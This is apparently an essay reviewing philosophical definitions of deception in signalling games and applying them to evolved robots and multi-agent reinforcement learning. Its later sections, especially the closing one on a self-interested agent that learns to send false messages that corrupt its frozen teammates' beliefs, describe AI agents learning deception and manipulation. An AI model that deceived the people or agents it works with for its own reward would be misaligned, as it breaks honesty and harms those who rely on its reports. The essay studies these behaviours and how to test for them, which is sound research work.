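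In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the shared signal gives each of the two types a probability of 1/2. The beach is worth 8 to him, while dry land or water would be worth 5 on average, so he chooses the beach. An amphibious female then gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Her signal also raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Skyrms used a variant of this game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible in equilibrium.

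Fallis and Lewis reply with the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The chance that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even if it is under the second. Nobody has misled you, because you have only ruled out a false possibility. The male's beliefs change in the same way when he learns that the female is not aquatic. On this view, the shared signal is concealment because it withholds part of the truth.

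They also object to Skyrms's test of benefit. In another of their games, an amphibious female can send a misleading signal that makes her seem terrestrial, for a payoff of 4, or a truthful one that reveals she is amphibious, for a payoff of 0. She also has a third signal that gives the male no information, for a payoff of 12. Her current mixture of signals gives her an average of 4.5, which is more than the misleading signal gives her, so selection will make that signal rarer. The misleading signal still satisfies Skyrms's definition because it benefits her compared with the truth, even though nothing is maintaining it.

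Fallis and Lewis keep the idea that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they change both tests. A signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and the benefit must explain why senders keep using it. Their clearest example is a game in which females have only two signals. Terrestrial females use one, while amphibious and aquatic females share the other. An amphibious female would get 10 if the male knew her type, but she gets only 2 from the shared signal and 5 from the terrestrial signal, so selection favours imitation. When amphibious females imitate two times in seven, a male who receives the terrestrial signal from one of them lowers his probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis call this deception, but Skyrms's definition excludes it because the female gets less than the 10 she would get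 if the male knew her type.

Their example of deception at equilibrium is closer to bluffing. In Skyrms's original game, terrestrial females send one signal 7/9 of the time and another the rest of the time, and amphibious females do the reverse. Males go to the beach after either signal. An amphibious female misleads the male when she sends the signal that terrestrial females usually send. As with a bet on the Jack in Kuhn poker, she gains nothing extra by doing so, because either signal gives her a payoff of 10. Mixing signals benefits the females because it keeps males too unsure of a female's type to choose dry land or water.

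### Three rival definitions

Peter Godfrey-Smith also rejected the idea that telling half the truth is deceptive. He proposed looking at what keeps a signal in use. Some uses help to stabilise communication, while others, like the false alarms of the boy who cried wolf, would undermine it if they became more common. He counts the second kind as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis find counterexamples in the equilibrium just described. An amphibious female who sends the mostly amphibious signal gives the male more accurate beliefs, yet if such females did so more than 8/9 of the time, he would start choosing the water and the equilibrium would break down. The misleading signal has no such effect, however often they send it. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, Martínez (2015) also describes games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without destroying communication.

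McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, compares each sender with the rest of the population. This covers the case where a receiver knows how senders generally use a signal but not how this one does. In Fallis and Lewis's summary, a sender misuses a signal if knowing that it came from her, rather than from an average sender, would make the true state more probable and some false state less probable. She deceives if the misuse also benefits her. A rogue who says "I love you" to everyone fits this definition well. But under it, there is no deception in a population where all senders use the same misleading policy. McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, nonetheless concludes that universal deception is possible in equilibrium, so the senders in such an equilibrium must differ from one another. Misuse can also be harmless.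 If the population's signal moves the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), a rogue who sends it in the first state may be misusing it, but the receiver still ends up closer to the truth.

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) abandons probabilities as the measure of error. It counts a trait as deceptive if the trait's function is to cause in the receiver the same representational state that some model would cause, but with false content, by partly copying the model. A stick insect qualifies even though it sends no signal, because the function of its shape is to make predators represent a branch. Merely preventing a true representation does not qualify, so the shared signal in Skyrms's game is again concealment. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a predator that cannot tell which one it sees is still right to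 avoid it.

The mimicry account applies only to receivers that represent things, and it requires a definition of what they represent. For Artiga and Paternotte, a representation need only be a state that is about some part of the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, and insects may have such states. They leave open which theory should determine a state's content.

### Martínez's cooperative females

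Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats sender and receiver as jointly building a channel that turns states into acts, and asks how well the whole channel serves each of them. In Skyrms's game, the equilibrium best for females gives females an average of 10 and males 8.67, while the one best for males gives females 4.67 and males 10. A channel halfway between them gives females 7.33 and males 9.33, so each side gets exactly half of what it would gain by moving from the other's preferred equilibrium to its own.

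In one version of this channel, each signal recommends a place, which the male then chooses. Terrestrial females recommend dry land 30% of the time and the beach 70% of the time. Amphibious females recommend water 70% of the time and the beach 30% of the time, and aquatic females always recommend water. When an amphibious female recommends the beach, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and she gets 10 instead of 2. This is deceptive under Skyrms's definition. Fallis and Lewis's stricter test of accuracy does not exclude this case, because the male's beliefs become less accurate on all three standard measures.

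Martínez objects to calling the arrangement manipulation, because a fair-minded designer acting for both sides could have chosen it, though he doesn't reject Skyrms's definition outright. He argues that if the word applies at all, it must apply to both sides, since males can also manipulate females by refusing to go to the beach. The online essay *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts much of this but still distinguishes signals optimised to reflect the world from signals optimised to control what others decide.

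A male who ignored all signals would choose water and average 6.67, so males gain by listening even in the equilibrium that is best for females. A deceptive signal, in Skyrms's sense, can therefore belong to a policy that leaves the receiver better off overall. The halfway channel is a good objection to calling every such signal exploitative, but we can learn less from it about behaviour that has arisen from competition, because it is not an equilibrium. A female who recommended the beach more often would earn more, so neither selection nor training by individual reward would preserve the channel.

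### The predatory firefly in numbers

Suppose a male firefly is approaching a patch of grass that holds a mate with probability 0.45, a predator with probability 0.05, and nothing with probability 0.5. Mates and predators both flash, and their flashes look the same. If he sees a flash, the patch isn't empty, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a mate rises to 0.9 and the probability of a predator to 0.1.

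| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flash | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| After the flash | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the flash came from a predator, the male doubles the probability he gives to a predator, which is the truth. He also doubles the probability he gives to a mate, which is the mistake that will kill him. Under Skyrms's definition, a signal misleads if it raises the probability of any false state, so the flash misleads. For Fallis and Lewis, the case is like the shell game, and the flash does not mislead.

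Measures of accuracy do not settle the matter. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, write the Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, as

$$B = \sum_i (c_i - w_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the probability given to state $i$, and $w_i$ is 1 if that state is actual and 0 otherwise. With a predator in the grass, the score before the flash is

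$$0.45^2 + (0.05 - 1)^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.355,$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.9^2 + (0.1 - 1)^2 + 0^2 = 1.62.$$

Higher scores are worse, so by this measure the flash has made the male's beliefs less accurate. But the logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the actual state, and it improves because the penalty $-\ln P(\text{predator})$ falls from 3.00 to 2.30.

The Brier score depends on where the remaining error lies. Before the flash, most of the male's error was split between "mate" and "nothing", and now all of it is on "mate". The score also depends on how likely each possibility was before the flash. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about the same puzzle, gives a mate a probability of 1/3, a predator 1/6 and nothing 1/2, and with those numbers the Brier score improves from 1.06 to 0.89. By this measure, a predator's flash misleads the male only if predators are rare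 enough.

Fallis and Lewis have argued that a good measure should never penalise someone for eliminating a false possibility, which would rule out the Brier score. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that this ignores how close different falsehoods are to the truth. The reply seems right for the firefly. When a predator is present, "nothing there" is false, but a male who believes it stays away and survives. Suppose that approaching is worth 10 to him if there is a mate, −50 if there is a predator and −5 if there is nothing. Before the flash, approaching has an expected value of −0.5, so he should stay away. The flash rules out "nothing there" and makes him more confident that there is a mate, a fatal error if the signal comes from a predator. The expected value of approaching rises to 4, so he goes.

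An example from a reader's comment on the essay makes the logarithmic score look even worse. Someone is searching for an object that could lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the logarithmic score improves. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, and the seeker walks directly away from the object. A definition of deception that classifies this as informing the seeker defeats its own purpose. The Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.75 to 0.89.

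### A flash that males allow for

This calculation applies to a male that already knows how often predators flash. When predators first imitated the mating signal, males had no reason to suspect them, so a male that saw a flash behaved as if it certainly came from a mate. That belief would have been inaccurate by any measure. Males then adapted and began to behave as if a flash were more likely to come from a predator.

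If a fraction $f$ of predators flash, the probability of a predator after a flash is $0.05f/(0.45 + 0.05f)$. This is below the original 0.05 as long as $f$ is less than about 0.47. By the logarithmic score, predators therefore mislead fully informed males only while fewer than about 47% of predators flash. Above that threshold, the score no longer counts the flash as deceptive, even though more males die. Fallis and Lewis accepted this result in 2019, calling the flash sneaky but not deceptive. Sobel's definition, which compares a signal with the alternatives, doesn't count the flash as deceptive either when all predators flash, because a male who saw no flash would rule out a predator altogether.

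The other definitions give various answers:

| Definition | When the first predators flash | When males have allowed for them |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | deceptive | deceptive |
| Godfrey-Smith | deceptive | deceptive |
| McWhirter | deceptive | depends on who belongs to the population |
| Fallis and Lewis (2019) | deceptive | not deceptive |
| Artiga and Paternotte | deceptive once selection has favoured the flash | deceptive |

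Godfrey-Smith holds that predators parasitise a signal that mates keep in use. With the payoffs above, males would do better to ignore flashes if predators became more than a fifth as common as mates. By McWhirter's test, predators misuse the flash if they and mates form a single population of senders, because a flash from a known predator means something quite different from an average flash. If predators form a separate population, none of them misuses the flash, because they all flash alike. On the mimicry account, the first mutant's flash has no function yet, because a trait gets its function from a history of selection.

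A trick is presumably still a trick after its victims learn how often to expect it. The essay on lying points out that the male shares an interest with mates but not with predators, a difference his probabilities leave out. It draws on work by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who base a signal's meaning on the part of the game in which sender and receiver share an interest. Males and mates both gain when the male finds the mate, so the flash means "mate here", and it is false when a predator sends it. Fallis and Lewis also changed their position later. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) gives their new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

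We can test this asymmetry without knowing what fireflies think. Males would keep approaching flashes if predators stopped flashing, and they would do better. If mates stopped flashing instead, every flash would come from a predator, and males that approached would die out. The males' response therefore depends on the mates' use of the signal, not the predators'. An experimenter could run the same test on trained agents by removing one group of senders and retraining the receivers.

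### Robots that evolved to use lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) watched this kind of signalling evolve from scratch. They simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc around one of them. A robot gained a point for each 50-millisecond step it spent on the food disc and lost a point for each step on the poison disc. Up to eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot could also emit blue light that the others could see, and it lost no points for doing so.

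Each robot's controller was a neural network with 30 connections, whose strengths came from the robot's artificial genome. The network did not change during the robot's life. Each population contained 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations, starting from random genomes. In each generation, the best 20% supplied the genomes for the next one, with mutation and recombination. The researchers varied whether the ten colony members were clones or unrelated, and whether selection picked the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each combination 20 times, along with control runs in which the blue lights were disabled.

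| Colony members | Selection picks | What the lights did | Time lit on poison, in runs that signalled poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | colonies | marked food in 12 runs, poison in 8 | 82.3% |
| Clones | individuals | marked food or poison | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | colonies | marked food or poison | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | individuals | shone away from food | not applicable |

In the first three combinations, colonies with lights did better than the controls. The robots generally approached blue light where it marked food and avoided it where it marked poison. Unrelated robots under individual selection did worse with lights than without them. They tended to shine when far from the food, but in 17 of the 20 runs robots were still attracted to blue light.

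Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. Early robots shone at random, but once they could find food they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there. Robots evolved to approach this cue, so shining elsewhere could then draw competitors away from the food. In support of this explanation, the attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations.

Mitri and colleagues examined the process more closely, using unrelated robots, individual selection and again 100 groups of ten. They first made all robots emit light at random half the time. Blue light became a cue to the food without any selection on the light itself. From the third generation on, it was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, robots were significantly attracted to it.

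Then they let the use of the light evolve. Their index of information compares how evenly the food is distributed over the four quarters of a robot's field of view, ranked by how much blue light each contains:

$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of that distribution. $I$ is 0 when blue light carries no information about the direction of the food and 1 when it gives the direction perfectly. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell as robots stopped shining near food. After generation 52, they were less likely to shine there than near poison.

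The suppression was never complete. Over the last ten generations, robots near food still shone about 12% of the time on average, though 61.5% of robots never shone there and 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a loss of selection pressure. When blue light is a good guide to food, other robots follow it, so a robot that shines while feeding attracts others to the food. As robots stop shining, the light becomes a poorer guide, fewer robots follow it, and shining becomes less of a disadvantage. Mutations then introduce robots that shine near food about as fast as selection removes them. The link between attraction to the light and selection pressure was weak, with an average correlation of 0.13, and was significant in only 11 of 20 runs.

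Lowering the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through cut shining near food by a third, to 8%, as this explanation would predict. The amount of information didn't fall, though, because the robots also became better at finding food and crowded around it more densely.

### Going dark and shining in the wrong place

Two changes could make blue light a worse guide to food. Robots can turn off their lights while feeding, which is concealment, or shine them where there is no food, which may be misdirection. A robot that shines only when away from food does both, and its light pattern doesn't show which behavior benefits the robot.

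If all the robots had stopped emitting light, they would have done no worse than the control colonies, which had no lights. The unrelated, individually selected colonies of Floreano and colleagues did do worse, so light must have harmed their performance. Robots driving towards lights in the wrong place would explain this. But some of the loss could also have come from too much accurate information, if robots followed light to the food and got in each other's way.

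It is also unclear whether the robots that approached blue light were making a mistake. If their attraction was left over from earlier, as Floreano and colleagues suggest, they were acting on a false belief in the behavioural sense, like the guard who still assumes the thief's old habits. But the later experiment suggests that blue light remained useful. Suppose that eight robots are feeding and each shines 12% of the time, while two others wander and each shines half the time. Each group produces about one light on average, but the feeders' light always comes from the same small area. A robot that approaches blue light will then do better than one that ignores it, and the wanderers' lights will mislead it only sometimes.

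In the experiment by Mitri and colleagues, the evidence for concealment is therefore much stronger than the evidence for false signalling. Shining near food decreased more than shining elsewhere, and it measurably harmed the robot that did it. There is no penalty for producing light elsewhere, so that light may be a by-product, the random shining that remained after selection had suppressed it near food. An experimenter could test this by switching off one robot's light whenever it is away from food. The robot's score should fall if its light was luring rivals away, and stay the same if only its darkness near food mattered.

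### From selection to reward

The definitions of Skyrms and of Fallis and Lewis are not limited to genes. In the standard model of selection, a signal becomes more frequent when it yields more than the sender's current average, and simple learning rules work in much the same way. Artiga and Paternotte's functions can also come from learning. A trained agent's movement could therefore have the function of causing a false representation, although it would not have that function when it first appeared during random exploration, just as the first mutant's flash did not.

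Skyrms asks whether a signal earns more than full disclosure would. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead strengthen an action when it does better than the policy's current average. The female who earned 4 from a misleading signal did better than she would have with full disclosure but worse than her average of 4.5, so such a method would train her to stop sending the signal. To find out whether training maintains a misleading action, researchers should compare it with the other actions the policy takes in that state.

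Relatedness is harder to carry over to reinforcement learning. Clones in the robot experiments evolved honest signals even under individual selection, because a gene that helped a robot's nine companions was helping copies of itself. Developers often train several agents with one shared network, which makes the agents look like clones. But if each agent has its own reward, a typical learning rule credits a flash only with what the flashing agent earned afterwards. The extra food its companions find reinforces following the light, but not flashing. Agents that share a network but not a reward may therefore behave like the unrelated robots. Rewarding the whole group for its total score is closer to selection between colonies.

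As with weak selection, when an action hardly affects reward, training leaves it close to wherever chance or exploration put it. More than a tenth of the robots still lit up at the food most of the time after 500 generations, although it did them no good. A single trained agent that flashes in an odd place may likewise be little evidence that training favoured flashing there. The robot researchers could tell selection pressure from chance because they had 20 independent runs of each experiment and could compare robots that lit up with robots that didn't.

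## Informative messages that no agent uses

The robots that emitted light at the food gained nothing by it, but they had evolved among robots that followed lights. A message can become informative even when no agent has ever been able to respond to it. Lowe and colleagues found such messages in 2019 when they trained pairs of agents on small games with a message channel. They traced the cause to the architecture of the agents' neural networks. This is probably the clearest demonstration in multi-agent learning that informative messages can arise as a by-product. Researchers can therefore test a claim of learned deception by retraining the sender with a channel that delivers only noise and checking whether the suspicious pattern returns.

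### Small games with a message channel

In a matrix game, two agents choose actions at the same time and a table gives each agent's payoff. Lowe and colleagues added an exchange of messages. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and sends a symbol back, and then both act. In the smallest version, each agent has two actions and four possible symbols, and sending a symbol carries no payoff penalty. Both agents can see each other's payoffs, so each has to guess only the other's next move. Their payoffs differ, but they usually have some interests in common.

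When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the messages carried almost no information about the agents' actions, and none in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents adapted to each other's habits instead. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs for every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made the other agent's move harder to predict, and the messages began to reveal it. Plots of one trained pair show an agent clearly announcing its next action. An observer would naturally conclude that the agents had learned to share their plans because it helped them coordinate.

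### Measuring the sender and the receiver

Two separate things have to happen for this conclusion to be right. The first is positive signalling, which means that an agent's messages $\bar m$ over an episode depend statistically on its observations $\bar o$ or its actions $\bar a$:

$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a.$$

The second is positive listening. A receiver with policy $\pi$ listens if some message $m$ changes its behaviour compared with a blank message $\mathbf{0}$:

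$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where the double bars stand for a distance between the courses of events that would follow. Almost any agent with a message channel meets both conditions slightly, so the useful question is how strongly it does so.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) tightened the second definition. A receiver listens with sensitivity $s$ if its response to a message differs from its response to at least $s$ other messages. A guard that looks up in the same way at every noise listens under the original definition, but its sensitivity is only 1 because its response to a noise differs only from its response to silence.

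Speaker consistency measures positive signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC = \sum_{a} \sum_{m} p(a,m) \log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. If messages and actions are independent, the result is 0. If an observer can always tell from the message which of two equally common actions will follow, the result is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. A value of 0.2 corresponds to messages that raise the observer's accuracy in guessing the next action from 50% to about 80%.

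The causal influence of communication measures positive listening. Lowe and colleagues calculate it by intervening on the message:

1. Draw a new game, and read from the sender's network the probability $p(m)$ of each message it might send.
2. Give the receiver each message in turn, keeping everything else the same, and record the probability $\pi_R(a \mid o, m)$ of each action.
3. Calculate how far those probabilities depend on the message:

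$$\sum_{m} p(m) \sum_{a} \pi_R(a \mid o, m) \log \frac{\pi_R(a \mid o, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\,\pi_R(a \mid o, m')}.$$

4. Average the result over many games.

It matters that the third step happens within each game. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools all the games and measures the correlation between one agent's messages and the other's actions. Suppose a sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. With random payoffs, either reply is best equally often, so after any given message the receiver plays each action half the time. The pooled correlation is then zero, even though the receiver uses every message to choose its action.

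Causal influence can also miss a receiver's response to messages. The formula weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it, so the score is zero when the sender always sends the same message in a given game, however much the receiver's action depends on the message. This probably had little effect in the 2×2 games, where the trained agents' messages were still fairly random, with an average entropy of 1.116 against a maximum of 1.386.

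The published scores also have an odd offset. By the formula, a receiver that ignores its messages should score 0, but the lowest scores that Lowe and colleagues report for the three sizes of game are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the numbers of messages available (4, 6 and 10). The paper doesn't explain this, though a stray factor inside the logarithm, equal to the number of messages, would add exactly that amount. Since the paper treats the minimum as "no effect", scores should be judged by their distance above it. In 2×2 games, the average score was 1.408, only 0.022 above the minimum, and 89.3% of games scored within 2% of the minimum. In 8×8 games, 99.9% did.

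### Training with scrambled messages

The low scores suggest that receivers were ignoring the messages by the end of training. Receivers might still have used them earlier, so Lowe and colleagues trained new agents under three other conditions. In one, each agent saw a random symbol instead of the other's message throughout training. In another, the part of the network that chooses messages kept its random starting values. In the third, each agent had separate networks for actions and messages.

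| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 | Average reward, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message head untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference to speaker consistency, which here compares agents' actions with the messages they sent, not with the random symbols the other agent received. With scrambling, no message could have earned reward by influencing the other agent. The differences in reward are also well within the margin of error.

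Messages can be informative even when no agent uses them because an agent's actions and messages depend on shared layers. In the normal design, an agent's network turns the payoff tables into internal features. Two small output layers, or heads, use these features, one to choose the action and the other to choose the message. The action head can only divide the features with a straight line, so training pushes games that call for different actions into different regions. Because the message head uses the same features, even an untrained one will tend to favour different messages in different regions.

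Suppose that a single feature equals +1 when the agent is about to play its first action and −1 when it is about to play its second. An untrained message head happens to give two messages weights of 0.7 and −0.7. The softmax then makes the first message 80% likely before the first action and 20% likely before the second. That alone gives a speaker consistency of about 0.2, even though no message has ever been rewarded.

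Lowe and colleagues checked this by plotting the last hidden layer for 100 random games. The games clustered by the agent's action in shared networks but not in separate message networks. They report that speaker consistency disappears when messages have their own network. This holds for the 2×2 and 8×8 games, but in the 4×4 games speaker consistency was still 0.124, well above the 0.008 for random messages, so shared layers may not be the only cause. The same general pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly, with a memory of the last five rounds and a different learning algorithm.

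To find out why receivers ignored informative messages about their opponent's plans, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message made little difference, because both payoff tables were already visible and revealed nearly as much about the action.

Receivers can come to rely on messages when the sender knows something they cannot see. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a game in which only the sender knows the target. The receiver chose correctly 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled message and 50.0% with none. An observer who looked only at the senders could conclude that receivers were using the messages both in this game and in games where they ignore them.

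### Why blanking the channel can mislead

For claims about deception, scrambling the channel tests whether the behaviour was reinforced for its effect on a receiver, just as retraining the thief with a blind guard does. If the behaviour appears as often as before, the receiver's response did not produce it. If it disappears, it is much less likely to have been a by-product, but the message might still have been honest.

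A simpler test is to train the agents normally and then replace the messages with zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A receiver that has always had some symbol in its input may play badly without one, even if it never got any information from the symbols. Inspecting the network's connections doesn't settle the matter either. In the matrix games, the connections from the message inputs were about as strong as those from the payoff tables, though the messages hardly affected behaviour.

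Comparing agents trained with a channel to agents trained without one avoids unfamiliar inputs. However, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a channel adds capacity to the network, which might help an agent learn even if nothing useful passes through it. Scrambling the messages keeps the extra capacity and removes only the connection between what one agent sends and what the other receives.

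Another solution is to replace the message with a real one from a different occasion. Zhang and Emu (2026) did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* with language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the sender's message raised the share of competition mathematics problems the receiver solved by 15 percentage points, compared with no message. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points, so only the other 6.67 came from content about the problem at hand. On easier arithmetic problems, an irrelevant message lowered the receiver's score by 6.17 points and having the right content raised it by 5.17, so the sender's actual message lowered the score by only one point overall.

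The samples were small, with 60 competition problems and 100 arithmetic ones, but the comparison shows how an experimenter could credit a message with an effect that almost any message would have had. The same mistake is possible with a false message, so an experimenter who wants to show that its content misled a receiver should compare it with another genuine message as well as with silence.

Good results don't show that the agents understood each other, either. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents learned to coordinate through signals. After 100 episodes, receivers met the sender's intent in 56% of cases, and the paper counts the other 44% as successful misunderstandings. That share fell to 2% after 10,000 episodes.

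Some researchers now train agents to score well on these measures. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can be necessary. If the sender's symbols are random, the receiver does best to ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. Agents often stay stuck in this state, so Eccles and colleagues reward senders for varying their messages with their situation and receivers for varying their actions with the messages. The sender's bonus produces positive signalling whether or not any agent listens, so informative messages from an agent trained this way are no evidence that the messages served a purpose in the task.

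Their measure of listening does improve on blanking. It accounts for all of the sender's earlier messages and compares the receiver's behaviour with a prediction of what the receiver would do without seeing them. The network learns to make this prediction from blanked inputs, so those inputs are no longer unfamiliar.

Papers use the name "speaker consistency" for different measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the similarity of the messages that agents send about the same type of event. An agent that always sent the same message would get a perfect score on this version and zero on the original.

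### Communication or manipulation

Positive signalling and positive listening together show that information is passing between agents, but not who benefits from it. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, studied this question with a game in which a sender and a receiver each have a target point on a circle, a fixed angle apart. The sender sends a message about the targets, the receiver picks a point, and each player loses more the further that point is from its own target. The players' interests are identical when the angle is 0 degrees, while at 180 degrees one player's gain is the other's loss.

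A receiver with no information will be 90 degrees from each target on average. Suppose the targets are 120 degrees apart. Under one policy, the message leads the receiver to a point halfway between them, 60 degrees from each, so both players do better than 90. Under another, the message leads the receiver to the sender's target. The sender's distance is then 0 and the receiver's is 120, which is worse than the 90 it would average with no information. The receiver relies heavily on the message under both policies, so causal influence can be equally high. The combined distance is also 120 degrees under both, so joint reward can't distinguish them either.

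Noukhovitch and colleagues solve this by counting an exchange as communication only if both agents benefit. If only the sender benefits, they call it manipulation. They found that agents with partly conflicting interests could learn to communicate using standard learning algorithms, and that they communicated more when their interests overlapped more.

This test applies to a whole policy, so it can miss individual deceptive messages, such as those in Martínez's halfway channel. The result for the firefly's flash depends on whether we count mates and predators as one sender or two.

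### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned influence into a reward. In addition to what an agent $k$ earns from the environment, it gets

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\!\left[\,p(a^j \mid m^k, s^j)\;\middle\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\right],$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the first set of probabilities departs from the second. The first set is what agent $j$ will probably do after agent $k$'s message $m^k$, given what $j$ can see, $s^j$. The second is what $j$ would do on average over the messages $k$ might have sent. Apart from the reward, this is essentially the causal influence of communication.

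In two games where agents gather apples and do best as a group if they cooperate, agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of training. In one of the games, Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone, with no reward from the apples. An agent's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, apparently because receivers responded only when a message was worth responding to.

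*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent gets this reward for changing another agent's actions whether or not anyone benefits. A false message that sends a rival the wrong way earns as much reward as a true one that moves it equally far. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that physical actions could influence others in uncooperative ways, but argue that messages are safe because receivers can ignore them. Since receivers learn only from the environment's reward, they should respond only if responding helps them. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents that were influenced most also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

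The correlation doesn't show that influence caused the higher earnings, because a run in which agents learned well for other reasons could have produced both better listeners and better gatherers. The argument also has a gap, because a receiver learns to respond to messages that help it on average, even if some of them harm it. Male fireflies, for example, keep responding to flashes that are sometimes fatal. Jaques and colleagues limit the claim to agents that meet repeatedly, where a liar would lose its influence over time. The claim might not hold for a single encounter.

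Training on influence alone also makes it harder to apply definitions of deception that require the sender to benefit. The messages in Cleanup were certainly reinforced for their effect on receivers, so they were not by-products, but the benefit to the sender was a bonus the researchers had invented. If such an agent's message sent a rival to an empty field and the agent gained no apples, the message would count as deception under Skyrms's definition only if the bonus counted as a payoff.

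### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

A receiver can learn to ignore messages only while it is still training. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained teams of agents to share what they could see and maximise their combined reward. They then froze the team's policies and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. Finally, they let the rest of the team resume training.

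The agents had three tasks. In the first, six agents explored a grid, each earning a point for every square it was the first to enter. The second was similar, but only squares in the right half counted. In the third, 16 agents moved around a small warehouse, and each earned a point for every time step it spent at its own goal.

| Task | Self-interested agent: silent | With messages | After team retrained | Teammates: other agent silent | With messages | After retraining |
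|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring one half | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages more than doubled the self-interested agent's average score in every task and lowered its teammates' scores, which counts as manipulation under Noukhovitch and colleagues' test. The "silent" condition is less suspect than blanking usually is, because these agents hear only teammates within a certain distance and so should be used to hearing nothing from some of them. However, the scores varied a lot, especially for the silent agent in the warehouse.

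Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter, a network that reconstructs an agent's observations from its messages, on the cooperative agents. It reconstructed their observations fairly accurately, but when applied to the self-interested agent, it showed explored areas and goals that did not match the real ones. This alone does not prove that the messages were false, because the agent might have invented its own code that the interpreter couldn't read. But the teammates were frozen, so they could not have learned a new code. A second interpreter, trained on the teammates' internal states after they had combined all the messages, showed that their estimates of which squares had been explored became wrong when the self-interested agent could send messages.

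Few experiments come this close to observing a false belief in a receiver. Together with the sender's gain, this evidence makes a strong case for misdirection. The lies are very unlikely to be a by-product, partly because the learning rule adjusted the self-interested agent's messages according to how they changed its teammates' probabilities of acting and how those actions affected its own reward. The rule required access to the teammates' networks during training, so the result doesn't show that an agent learning only from its own experience would discover the same lies.

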